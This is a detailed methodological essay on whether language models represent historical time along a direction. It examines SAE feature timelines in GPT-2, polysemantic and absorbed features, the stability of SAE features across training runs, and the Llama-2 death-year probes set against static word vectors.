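Angles depend on the choice of centre too. Measured from the origin, features at (0.1, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.2) have angles of 45° and 34°. Measured from (0, 0.1), the angles are 0° and 18°, which reverses their order. The post doesn't say whether its polar coordinates are centred on the origin or on the mean of the year features.

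Subtracting the mean considerably changed a later result about weekdays. *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* (2026) compared the vectors for different weekdays in Gemma-2-2b, using the cosine of the angle between them. All the days looked almost identical in the model's activations, while the features from a cross-layer transcoder (a relative of the SAE) separated them cleanly. Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic then suggested subtracting the mean first. With the mean removed, neighbouring days in the activations were weakly similar and distant days clearly dissimilar, and most of the transcoder's advantage disappeared. An update to the post describes the remaining finding as much more modest.

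### Choosing features that have dates

Most features, such as one for commas or for the word "although", have no date, so someone has to decide which features to include. In the calendar post, a person looked for features clearly associated with some period, and the plot labels a random subset of those. The team called this cherry-picking, but only to the extent that a feature needed a date that could be estimated.

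Having a person decide which features are datable is a reasonable way to illustrate a pattern, but a risky way to test for one. If the person can see where each feature falls, its position could influence the decision. A feature for "empire" might seem datable if it falls among the 1800s, but too vague to count if it falls beside 2010. This can happen without any cheating, because many features really are borderline. The post doesn't say whether the person could see the positions.

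The examples in the text can't settle the matter either. If the four politicians' features fell in random order, Hussein would come first and Trump last in 2 of the 24 possible orders, or 1 in 12. That would be mild evidence if someone had named the four in advance, but it is weaker because they were picked from a finished plot.

The evidence consists of examples, without a reported correlation between angle and date or a null distribution. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) did use a random baseline for the geometry of features in *The Geometry of Concepts*. They found that features that tend to occur together also lie closer together than they would if the geometry were random, and they measured the difference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) concerns time horizons instead of historical dates, but it reports Spearman's correlation between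 each principal component and the logarithm of the horizon. It still calls its plots descriptive rather than inferential, and cautions that two-dimensional projections of a 2,560-dimensional space can distort.

Apollo Research suspected that the interest in weekday circles reflects a streetlight effect, in which researchers find structure in two dimensions because that is where they can see it. The calendar plot has the same problem, though the structure it shows may still be real.

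### Word frequency as an explanation

The team consulted Google's Ngram data on how often words appear in printed books from each year, and suggested that these frequencies might explain why "medieval", "fascism" and "knight" were misplaced.

The idea is plausible. "Knight" is an Old English word, whereas English writers only coined "medieval" in the nineteenth century, long after the period it describes. A model trained on text might well associate "medieval" with the modern prose in which it appears. But then the plane would order words by when people wrote them, rather than events by when they happened. The two orders are nearly the same for recent politicians, because newspapers write about politicians while they are in office. They differ for history, which is where the plot was wrong.

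The team offered the explanation after seeing the errors, and it isn't hard to find a frequency curve that fits when any curve can be chosen. A fair comparison would assign two dates to every feature beforehand, the date of its subject and the year in which the word was most frequent, and measure which set of dates gives the higher tau. Words such as "medieval" and "dinosaur" would be the most useful because their two dates are so far apart.

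How common a word is across all periods could also affect its position. Li and colleagues found that word length was a similar distractor. Parallelograms such as man, woman, king and queen became much more regular once they removed the directions for such distractors. One could likewise remove a direction for word frequency from the decoder vectors and see whether the timeline remains.

### What the result has in its favour

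The strongest point in the post is that the team chose $p_1$ and $p_2$ using year features, and only then looked at other features, such as Obama's, in that plane. A probe fitted to politicians' dates could have put the politicians in order because it was trained to, but this plane was not fitted to those dates. If the order holds for many features, it needs an explanation, even if the explanation is that texts about Obama tend to contain the same years and vocabulary.

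The team also checked whether the plane was simply the most prominent structure in the dictionary. The direction they found corresponded to neither a single SAE feature nor a principal component of the whole decoder matrix, which makes it less likely that the timeline just reflects whatever varies most among features.

They then tried to find the plane without using labels. They used UMAP to reduce the decoder directions of the second-largest SAE to two dimensions while keeping near neighbours together as far as possible. HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points, then identified a cluster that corresponded to the individual year features. The principal components of that cluster gave nearly the same picture as those of the year features chosen by hand.

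The clustering shows that the year features form a natural group that the hand selection didn't create. It is weaker evidence for a timeline, because if the cluster contains mostly the same features as the hand-picked set, its principal components have to be similar, whatever they represent. Clustering also doesn't test the order of non-year features in the plane.

The clustering also didn't recover the weekdays or the months, and the team couldn't interpret the components of the vast majority of clusters. They said that they had spent very little time refining the approach and wanted to establish some basic case studies. As a case study, the post gives good reason to run a proper test.

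### Dating the features blind

A proper test would first use the year features to fix the plane, its centre, the starting angle and the direction of travel. Two raters who have not seen the plot or been told where any feature lies in the plane would then independently date a random sample of the dictionary's other features. For each feature, they would read the texts that activate it and either assign it a range of years or mark it as undatable. The blinding and random sampling would prevent a surprising position from affecting whether a feature counts.

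Date ranges complicate the scoring slightly, because "medieval" covers about a thousand years and Obama and Romney overlap. The simplest solution is to compute tau only over pairs whose ranges don't overlap. Several features for the same person should count as one, because large SAEs split concepts and five Trump features would otherwise count Trump five times. With 40 independent, datable features and no overlaps, tau would have a standard deviation of about 0.11 by chance, so a timeline as good as the plot suggests would be easy to detect. A useful addition would be tau for the best single direction in the plane, chosen using only the year features, because that would test the claim in the post's opening summary rather than the claim about angles.

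Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, came close to blind dating on newer models. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce a sublayer's output from its input. After finding features that activated on particular years, they had Google's Gemini 3 name people, places and events from specific years, and measured how strongly each feature activated on those names. Several features in Gemma 2 2B activated on names from their own part of the 2015 to 2024 period, and none activated on items with no particular date. Qwen3-4b behaved similarly, but the relationship in LLaMA 3.2 1B was limited.

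Since another model supplied the dates, the researchers couldn't adjust them to fit. But the experiment measured when features activate, and didn't test whether their decoder directions lie in date order. It also covered only ten years. One of the features they class as temporal is described as "coronavirus pandemic", which shows how hard it is to separate a year from its main topic. A feature for the pandemic would activate on names from 2020 even in a model with no representation of dates.

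### Comparison planes

Even a high tau on blind dates wouldn't show that the year plane is special. Political features might fall in rough historical order on many planes, because politicians who appear in the same news stories have similar vectors. One way to check this is to score the same dated features by their angle in the plane of the first two principal components of other clusters from the same dictionary.

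Omitting this kind of comparison has misled researchers. One group reported that the vectors for categories of animal form a simplex, the general version of a triangle or tetrahedron. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* repeated the analysis with random, nonsensical categories and also found simplices. Even random vectors from no trained model showed the reported geometry after the same preparatory transformation, because the shape is almost unavoidable in a space with so many dimensions.

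For a fair comparison between the year plane and planes from other clusters, each plane should get its best tau over all starting points and both directions, because the other clusters contain no years to fix the start and direction of the timeline. The dated features must also not come only from the 246 that lie far out in the year plane. Many of those features would lie near the centre of other planes, where their angles are mostly noise, and the year plane would score higher for that reason alone. A random sample from the whole dictionary avoids this.

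The choice of comparison clusters also matters, because clusters for punctuation or computer code would be easy to beat. A cluster of political features, or one for numbers that aren't years, would be a harder test. If a plane built from political features ordered Hussein, Obama and Trump just as well, the year features would have added nothing.

The last requirement is that the result be repeated on other SAEs. The eight sizes are not fully independent tests, because they were all trained on the same layer of the same model and their dictionaries overlap. When Bussmann and Leask compared the two smallest, 879 of the 1,536 features in the larger one had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with a feature in the smaller one. A timeline that appears in both should therefore not be counted as two separate findings.

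Separately trained SAEs can differ much more. *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features, lists matched pairs of features from two SAEs whose descriptions have little in common. In one pair, the first feature activates on mathematical markup and the second on the start of Go and Rust code blocks, and a GPT model rated their agreement at 2 out of 10. Leask himself later presented a paper titled *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* at ICLR 2025. Testing whether the timeline is a property of GPT-2 or of one dictionary would require training new SAEs from different random starting points, finding the plane afresh in each, and having raters date the new features without seeing their positions in the plane.

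## Features with more than one meaning

Raters who can't see the plot will still find features that have no single date. The GPT-2 plot labels each feature with the tokens that activate it most, so a feature labelled "knight" might cover medieval soldiers, the chess piece, people with the surname Knight, and sports teams such as the Vegas Golden Knights. A date of 1350, chosen to fit the soldiers, would be more than six centuries too early for the hockey team.

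### The arithmetic of a mixture

A polysemantic feature has several unrelated meanings but only one decoder direction, which training fits by least squares. Let $f(x)$ be how strongly the feature is active on text $x$, and let $r(x)$ be the part of the model's activation vector that the other features leave unexplained. With everything else held fixed, the best direction is

$$u = \frac{\sum_x f(x)\, r(x)}{\sum_x f(x)^2}$$

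so each text pulls the direction towards its own unexplained vector, in proportion to its activation. If we group the texts by meaning, then apart from its length

$$u \propto \sum_k w_k m_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

where $m_k$ is the average vector for meaning $k$, and $w_k$ is that meaning's share of the feature's total activation. The projection score is then proportional to $\sum_k w_k (m_k \cdot d)$, a weighted mean of the scores that the meanings would have had separately.

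If scores convert to years at a fixed rate, the dates average in the same way. A knight feature with 60% of its activation from texts about 1350 and 40% from texts about 1990 lands at

$$0.6 \times 1350 + 0.4 \times 1990 = 1606$$

which is in Shakespeare's lifetime, where neither meaning belongs.

The vector's length also affects the score. SAE training usually keeps decoder directions at length one, but a weighted mean of different unit vectors is shorter than that. If the two meanings are unit vectors at right angles, their weighted mean has length 0.72, and rescaling it to one multiplies the score by 1.39. If a score of zero stands for 1850, this moves the feature from 1606 to 1512, which is no better. The angle used in the GPT-2 plot doesn't depend on the vector's length, but the meaning whose vector lies further from the centre influences it more.

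Averaging tends to move features with mixed meanings towards the middle of the range. If a feature has two equally weighted meanings with unrelated dates, their mean varies only 71% as much as a single date. Rescaling the feature's vector to length one cancels this shrinkage if the meanings are at right angles, but only partly if they overlap, as the senses of one word probably do. Broad features also gather in the middle. A feature for "war" activates on texts about every period, so a position near the centre is correct but of little use for testing the order.

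Mixing also weakens the correlation between scores and dates. Suppose that every feature has two such meanings, that its score follows the mean of their dates, and that a rater records only one of them. Half the variance in the recorded dates then comes from the mean, and the other half from the rater's choice of meaning. The first share is the reliability $R$ of the dates, and random error of this kind shrinks a correlation by the square root of $R$:

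$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R}$$

With a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.9 appears as about 0.64. If the data are normally distributed, Kendall's tau falls from 0.71 to 0.44.

Because this shrinkage can hide a real date direction but can't create one, it is mainly a reason to be careful with negative results. In principle, we could divide the observed correlation by $\sqrt{R}$ to recover the true value. We usually estimate $R$ from how well two independent raters agree. But if both raters look only at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, they will tend to pick the same meaning, and their agreement will overstate the reliability.

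A meaning unrelated to time can make a feature come out too early or too late. The chess meaning of "knight" belongs to no particular period, but its vector will still have some projection on the date direction, because hardly any vector is exactly at right angles to it. The knight feature shifts toward whichever side that projection is on. Over many features, these shifts mostly act as noise, but they become a bias if the direction partly follows a topic such as sports coverage, because every feature with a sporting sense then shifts the same way.

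### Dating a feature from its texts

Every activating text contributes to the decoder direction, so a feature's date should come from all of them. Suppose 150 texts about medieval soldiers activate the knight feature at strength 8, and 400 texts about modern sports teams activate it at strength 2. The soldiers account for 1,200 units of activation and the teams for 800, which gives the 60:40 mixture above. But the 20 strongest examples are all about soldiers, so someone who labels the feature from those examples will call it "medieval knights" and date it to 1350.

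Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, note that most work on interpreting SAEs relies mainly on such top examples.

It is better to divide the feature's activations into bands from weak to strong and draw the same number of texts from each. Raters date each text blind. Each text then gets a weight equal to its activation times the total number of texts in its band. The feature's date is the weighted median of these dates, and its spread is the range that contains the middle half of the weight.

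The raters should date a text by the period it is about, not by when someone wrote it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the GPT-2 dictionaries learned from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Nearly all of those pages date from this century, so almost every feature would be modern by publication date.

For a feature with one meaning, the median and mean dates are close, and the median is safer because a single misdated text can't move it far. For the knight feature, the median is 1350, the mean is 1606, and the spread is 640 years. Such a large gap between the median and the mean is a sign that no single date describes the feature well.

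### Excluding, weighting and splitting

The simplest remedy is to exclude features whose spread exceeds some limit, such as 100 years. This removes the worst mixtures, but it also removes features with one broad meaning. It would drop "medieval", for example, and with it one of the clearest failures in the GPT-2 plot. Recent features are generally more specific than older ones, so a fixed limit could leave a test that covers little besides the twentieth century. Anyone who uses such a limit should report how many features remain from each period, along with the result without any exclusions.

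Weighting keeps every feature but gives less influence to those with a wide spread. It avoids an arbitrary cut-off, although it still favours recent features. If weights are inversely proportional to the square of the spread, a feature with a spread of 5 years counts a hundred times as much as one with a spread of 50. Treating every spread below, say, 25 years as 25 would limit the imbalance.

Splitting by meaning preserves the most information. A researcher sorts the texts that activate the feature into soldiers, chess and teams, averages the model's activation vectors within each group, and projects each average onto the date direction. If the date direction works, the average for soldiers should fall centuries before the one for the hockey team. But this tests the model's activations instead of the SAE's decoder directions. A decoder direction can't be split by meaning on its own, because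 any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. Splitting is therefore most useful for finding out why a particular feature is in the wrong place.

For the main test, I would apply a spread limit and also report the full result, provided the experimenter fixes the limit before seeing any projections.

The timing of that decision matters more than the rule itself.

Suppose the scores and dates are unrelated, and both are spread evenly over the same range. A researcher examines the quarter of features whose scores and dates disagree most, finds a second meaning in each, and drops them. The gap between score and date exceeds half the range for these features, which fill two opposite corners of the plot. Taking the range as one unit, dropping them raises the covariance from 0 to 5/144 and lowers each variance from 1/12 to 5/72, so the correlation becomes exactly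 0.5. If 45 of 60 features remain, that correlation is more than three standard deviations from zero by a standard test. Dropping only the tenth that disagree most gives a correlation of 0.23.

Excluding any one feature may be defensible, because it may really have more than one meaning. The result is still false, because nobody searched as hard for second meanings among the features that fit the date order.

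### Splitting and merging

This matters more if mixed features are common. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) measured how often different concepts share their most active units, in a base model and in SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. The SAEs had less overlap than the base model, but some of their units were still polysemantic.

A larger dictionary has room to give each sense of "knight" its own feature. Bricken and colleagues saw a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Larger SAEs also learn features that smaller ones miss. Bussmann and Leask found 657 features in their second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, such as one for "make sure", that had no close match in the smallest. When they added these features one at a time to the smallest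 dictionary, the reconstruction error fell in 628 cases.

Splits don't always follow meanings, though. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies of concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an artificial case in which a random dictionary of 1,000 features gets a better training score than the best dictionary of two features, although the data have no finer structure. Two knight features in a larger SAE are therefore weak evidence of two senses.

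Splitting can also hide date information. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that when several features represent a concept together, a method that scores each decoder direction separately finds only a diluted signal in each. So a year could be hard to detect if an SAE represents it through several features.

Large SAEs merge concepts as well. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two at a time. A larger one can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time, which the sparsity penalty favours.

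Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-SAE rebuilds each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The feature for Albert Einstein breaks down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The rugby feature's parts include references to Ireland and words starting with R. Given the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct description of the feature from five options 73% of the time.

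None of the parts listed for the Einstein feature is a date. If the feature falls in the early twentieth century, the "German" and "electricity" parts may be the reason, and the capital E part may have shifted it somewhat earlier or later. The meta-SAE accounts for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so there could also be a date component in the remainder.

### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues identified a less visible kind of mixing. Suppose one feature represents "starts with S" and another represents the word "short". Both apply whenever "short" occurs. The SAE can use one active feature instead of two by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leaving the "starts with S" feature inactive on that word. This lowers the sparsity penalty without making the reconstruction worse.

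In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S but did not activate on "short". A separate feature for "short" had a small component along the direction of a probe for the initial letter (cosine similarity 0.12). This similarity was about a fifth of the S feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. When the team removed this component, ablating the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of the word.

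Researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, and they think their measure probably underestimates it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, which increase as dictionaries become wider and sparser.

The same thing could happen with dates. If every text about Darwin would otherwise activate a nineteenth-century feature, the SAE can add that feature's direction to Darwin's feature and leave the century feature inactive for those texts. Someone who dates the century feature from the texts that activate it will then miss Darwin. Darwin's feature will also have a date component whose size depends on the SAE's width and sparsity. A timeline among decoder directions may therefore partly reflect how the SAE divided up the model's information.

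### Different random starts

SAEs also divide up that information differently from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs for Pythia 160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42% of them. Two for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30%. Even with nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations.

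Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale with 96 SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The type of SAE made a large difference:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
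|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of its strongest activations instead of penalising total activation. The dictionaries behind the GPT-2 timeline use the penalty, so they probably resemble the first row most. But the largest has six times as many features, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less.

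More training makes features more stable, but only up to a point. In the TopK setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference's. A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that another run would find the same features. Readable descriptions are no better as evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could still score highly for interpretability, while the share of stable features fell sharply.

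Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single run which features would be stable across runs. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70m, 64% of features were stable across three runs with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. In the 256 setting, most features were hardly ever active. The best single predictor was how close a feature's decoder direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours. With 64 active features, those closer to their neighbours were more likely to be stable, and this measure ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 82% of the time.

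GPT-2's single-year features form a tight cluster, so by this measure they should be fairly stable, but the results of Gerasimov and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Their unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they spanned much the same subspace in every run. When the team placed 20 features in a shared plane in an artificial dataset, SAEs recovered the plane better than the individual features, which reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If years also lie in a plane, new SAEs might find the same plane but divide it into different year features.

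Researchers can test whether two SAEs have the same year plane by comparing the planes. Let $p_1, p_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the first SAE's year plane, and let $q_1, q_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the second's. If the planes coincide, the singular values of the 2 × 2 matrix of dot products $p_i \cdot q_j$ are both 1. For two random planes in 768 dimensions, both are usually below 0.1.

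## Death years read from Llama-2 and from plain word vectors

Fitting a linear probe directly to a model's activations avoids the quirks of SAE dictionaries. The best-known timelines found this way are the ones Gurnee and Tegmark reported in Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. Three years later, Barenholtz repeated their analysis of when historical figures died and got almost the same accuracy from Llama-2. He then matched that accuracy with fixed vectors learned from Wikipedia's words and links. He interprets the results differently from Gurnee and Tegmark.

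### Three timelines

Gurnee and Tegmark assembled three sets of dated names:

- 37,539 historical figures from the past 3,000 years, dated by year of death. They kept the 350 most famous people who died in each decade, using a person's index number in Wikidata as a rough measure of fame.
- 31,321 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Many titles are generic, so each one came with its creator's name, as in "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody".
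- 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020, from desks that cover current events.

They ran each name through the model, took the residual stream at the last token, and fitted a ridge probe at every layer. They put all works by one creator on the same side of the train-test split, so the probe couldn't date one Queen song by learning the date of another.

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The table gives R-squared on held-out items at 60% of the model's depth, for the linear probe and a nonlinear one with 256 hidden units.

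| Model | Probe | Figures | Artworks | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Linear | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| | Nonlinear | 0.775 | 0.746 | 0.467 |
| Llama-2-13B | Linear | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| | Nonlinear | 0.818 | 0.808 | 0.656 |
| Llama-2-70B | Linear | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |
| | Nonlinear | 0.839 | 0.884 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe never beat the linear one by more than 0.014. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the model represents time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode it. The second claim is safer, because the nonlinear probe might have missed some nonlinear structure. On headlines with the 7B model, it did much worse than the linear probe, presumably because it overfitted.

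The probe was about as accurate without a prompt asking for the date as with one, but putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably reduced its accuracy.

To limit memorisation, the pair also fitted probes to only the largest principal components of the activations. A few components weren't enough, because the first several mostly separated types of item, such as songs from books. But the rank correlation rose early as components were added, and they argued that a feature must account for a fair amount of variance to appear in the top dozen. Barenholtz later found that 300 components of Llama-2-7B gave an R-squared of 0.76 on the historical figures, against 0.78 for all 4,096 dimensions. Memorisation by thousands of spare probe weights therefore doesn't explain the result well.

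### Withholding periods and types

A more serious worry is that the probe merely adds up separate century features. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark refitted the probe without a century of historical figures, a decade of artworks or a year of headlines, and checked how well it dated the missing items. They also tried leaving out whole types of item, such as all the books.

They scored both tests by proximity error, the share of items whose predicted dates are closer to the true date than the item's own prediction is. Suppose the probe dates Newton's death to 1800, which is 73 years late. His proximity error is the share of people whom the probe places within 73 years of 1727. Random predictions score 0.5. These are the averages for Llama-2-70B:

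| | Figures | Artworks | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period in the training data | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.182 |
| Period held out | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.200 |
| Type in the training data | 0.149 | 0.159 | 0.144 |
| Type held out | 0.149 | 0.271 | 0.219 |

Leaving out a century hardly changed the error. In the same paper's study of places, leaving out a country more than doubled the error, from 0.071 to 0.164.

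This holdout result counts against completely separate century features, but it doesn't establish much more. A random walk would pass the same test. Overlapping vocabulary would also produce this result, because texts about people who died in the 1750s share words with texts about the 1690s and the 1810s. Gurnee and Tegmark called their holdout results weak evidence, and they conjecture that the model represents each date as a mixture of nearby reference points, at several levels of detail. That differs from ordering all dates along a single direction.

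Holding out one type of historical figure made no difference, so one direction seems to work for all of them. Holding out a type of artwork raised the error a lot, but the rank correlation stayed high. (Songs were never held out because they make up most of the set.) The probe apparently put books in roughly the right order but shifted them all earlier or later, which could happen because books, films and songs are spread differently over the decades. A shared direction with a different starting point for each type would produce this pattern.

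### The same dates from word vectors

The paper drew objections at once. Marcus, in *muddles about models*, largely accepted the results but rejected the conclusion, because a correlation with space or time need not be a representation of either. He pointed to work from 2009 and 2017 that had recovered rough maps from text with much older techniques. He also quoted the computer scientist Ernie Davis, who bet that the model makes little use of the positions a probe finds. Gurnee and Tegmark had some evidence of use, since altering a single "time neuron" changed Llama-2's output, but whether the model uses this information is a separate question from whether a probe can decode it. The objectors wrote only about maps, and nobody had yet shown how well the older techniques would do on the death years.

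Barenholtz supplied the comparison. He replaced each name with the average of its words' static vectors, kept the original division into training and test data, and fitted the same kind of probe. R-squared on year of death was 0.42 with Word2Vec, 0.50 with GloVe and 0.57 with fastText. A good half of what the probe gets from Llama-2-7B is therefore available from 300 numbers per word, with no processing of context. (Why word statistics should contain a timeline is a separate question.)

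An earlier version of his paper suggests where this information comes from. It used 194 people, most with distinctive names. Names whose vectors were close to those for "ancient", "greek" and "mythology" tended to belong to people born early, while names close to "industrial" and "revolution" tended to belong to people born later. Two ordinary words are enough for a crude timeline, since similarity to "modern" minus similarity to "ancient" correlated with birth year at 0.63.

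Llama-2-7B still has an advantage of 0.28 over GloVe, and this advantage comes from the layers after the input. The model's starting vector for a name's last token gives only 0.31, and averaging the starting vectors over all the name's tokens gives 0.52, about the same as GloVe.

Those layers can work out whom a name refers to, but averaging the word vectors for "Francis Bacon" mixes the philosopher with every other Francis and with the food. To remove this handicap, Barenholtz used vectors for people instead of words, taken from a tool described in *Wikipedia2Vec* (Yamada, Asai and colleagues, 2018). The tool gives the subject of each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, and trains that vector to predict which other articles link to or from the article and which words appear around links to it.

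On the 4,707 test figures that have such a vector, the entity vectors reached an R-squared of 0.80 and Llama-2-7B reached 0.82. Resampling whole centuries gave a 95% interval of −0.04 to 0.05 for the difference, so the two are statistically indistinguishable. The entity vectors did better than Pythia-2.8B, an older and smaller language model, which reached 0.74.

### Dates beside names

The comparison favours the entity vectors in one respect, because they come with the person already identified. Llama-2 has to identify the person from a string of letters, which is a large part of the task. Barenholtz acknowledges this and presents the vectors as proof that fixed associations can be enough, rather than as a fair competitor. The vectors also cover only 63% of the figures, and these are easier to date, with Llama-2-7B scoring 0.82 on them and 0.68 on the rest.

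The word vectors may also benefit from how Wikipedia presents dates. Its articles often give dates in brackets after a person's name, and its articles on individual years list notable deaths. According to Yamada and colleagues, the tool turns many unlinked mentions of a name into links and then learns from the words on either side. Training could therefore make Newton's vector predict "1727" directly, using the text beside his name or a link to that year's article. However, Llama-2 was probably trained on the same sentences.

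The meaning of the static result depends on where the entity vectors get their date information. If it comes from the vocabulary of each period, the result supports the view that a timeline can be a by-product of words that change over time. If it comes from the numerals beside people's names, the vectors encode the dates themselves, in a simple form, and a direction that orders them by date could fairly be called a date direction. One could test this by deleting every year from the text and every year article from the links, retraining, and measuring how far R-squared falls. Part of this test needs no retraining, because Yamada and colleagues also released English vectors trained without the links between articles.

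### How much a century label explains

Barenholtz then asked what information a predictor needs to reach an R-squared of 0.8 on these data. He used oracles, which are hypothetical predictors that are given one fact about each person and predict the average death year of everyone who shares it. If the fact is whether the person died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or after 1400, the oracle scores 0.80. If it is the century of death, the oracle scores 1.00 after rounding.

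The reason is that dates in the test set span nearly 2,800 years. Deaths spread evenly over a century have a variance of $100^2/12$, or 833. The death years of figures with an entity vector have a standard deviation of 482 years, a variance of about 232,000. Knowing the century therefore leaves only 0.4% of the variance unexplained, and even a perfect timeline could raise R-squared by only 0.004. R-squared on this dataset almost entirely measures whether people are placed in roughly the right century.

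How well a model orders people within a century seems a better test. After subtracting each century's mean from the dates and the predictions, Barenholtz found a correlation of 0.12 for Llama-2-7B and 0.10 for Pythia. He concludes that no representation orders people meaningfully within centuries, and that the language models are better than word vectors mostly at sorting people into broad periods.

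But a low correlation is also what we should expect from a smooth timeline with large errors. Suppose that each prediction is the true date, pulled somewhat towards the overall mean, plus random error of the same typical size everywhere. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the dates and $s$ is the standard deviation within a century, the correlation within centuries will be

$$r_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{s^2} \cdot \dfrac{1 - R^2}{R^2}}}$$

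For the figures that have an entity vector, $\sigma$ is 482 years and $s$ is about 29, so Llama-2's R-squared of 0.82 gives a correlation of 0.13. The table shows the same comparison for all the vectors, using the same figures.

| Vectors | R-squared | Median error (years) | Correlation within centuries | Expected from a noisy timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.54 | 175 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
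| fastText, averaged words | 0.62 | 160 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.65 | 150 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entities | 0.80 | 109 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.74 | 124 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.82 | 84 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The close agreement implies that predicted dates rise about as steeply within a century as from one century to the next. A pure century label would give no rise within a century. The low correlations are therefore not evidence against a continuous timeline, and if anything they fit one slightly better than a set of steps. However, features for overlapping periods would produce the same slope, and the static vectors fit the formula as well as Llama-2 does.

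The same explanation fits another of the oracle results. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for that person's true century, R-squared rose from 0.78 to 0.94. He takes this as a sign that the order within centuries adds nothing. But if the model had a noisy timeline, averaging over each century would cancel the random error and leave only the pull towards the mean, giving an R-squared of $1 - 0.22^2$, or 0.95.

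A minority of very bad predictions also hides some of the chronological order. Llama-2's median error is 84 years, but its root-mean-square error is about 205 years, so most predictions are off by much less than that. A rank correlation within each century would give the bad predictions less weight.

### Taking the century out

Barenholtz also removed information from the activations to see what the probe depended on. Using only training items and no dates, he fit a linear map that predicts each activation vector from another description of the person, such as the GloVe vector. He then subtracted the prediction from the activations and fit a new probe to what remained.

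Removing the part of the activations predictable from static word vectors took out at most a third of their variance. But R-squared on year of death fell from 0.78 to between 0.29 and 0.33 for Llama-2-7B, and from 0.70 to between 0.21 and 0.25 for Pythia.

Removing that much variance of any kind could cause a drop like this, so he ran two controls. In one, he removed random directions that held the same share of the variance. In the other, he repeated the procedure but assigned the static vectors to the wrong people. Neither changed the probe's accuracy much, which shows that the drop comes from what the static vectors contain and not from the amount removed.

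The implications of this overlap are less clear, because any two descriptions that both contain a person's date will overlap in this way, whether or not one of them has a proper timeline. Barenholtz accepts that the experiment can't show whether the shared information goes beyond knowing the century.

He then removed the century itself by subtracting whatever a list of century labels could predict. This took out under 4% of the activations' variance and left an R-squared of at most 0.01. The arithmetic guarantees such a low R-squared even for a perfect timeline, so the test can't distinguish a timeline from a set of century labels. If a vector contained only the exact year of death, subtracting the century's average would leave a number between about −50 and 50, and 1450 and 1850 would leave about the same number.

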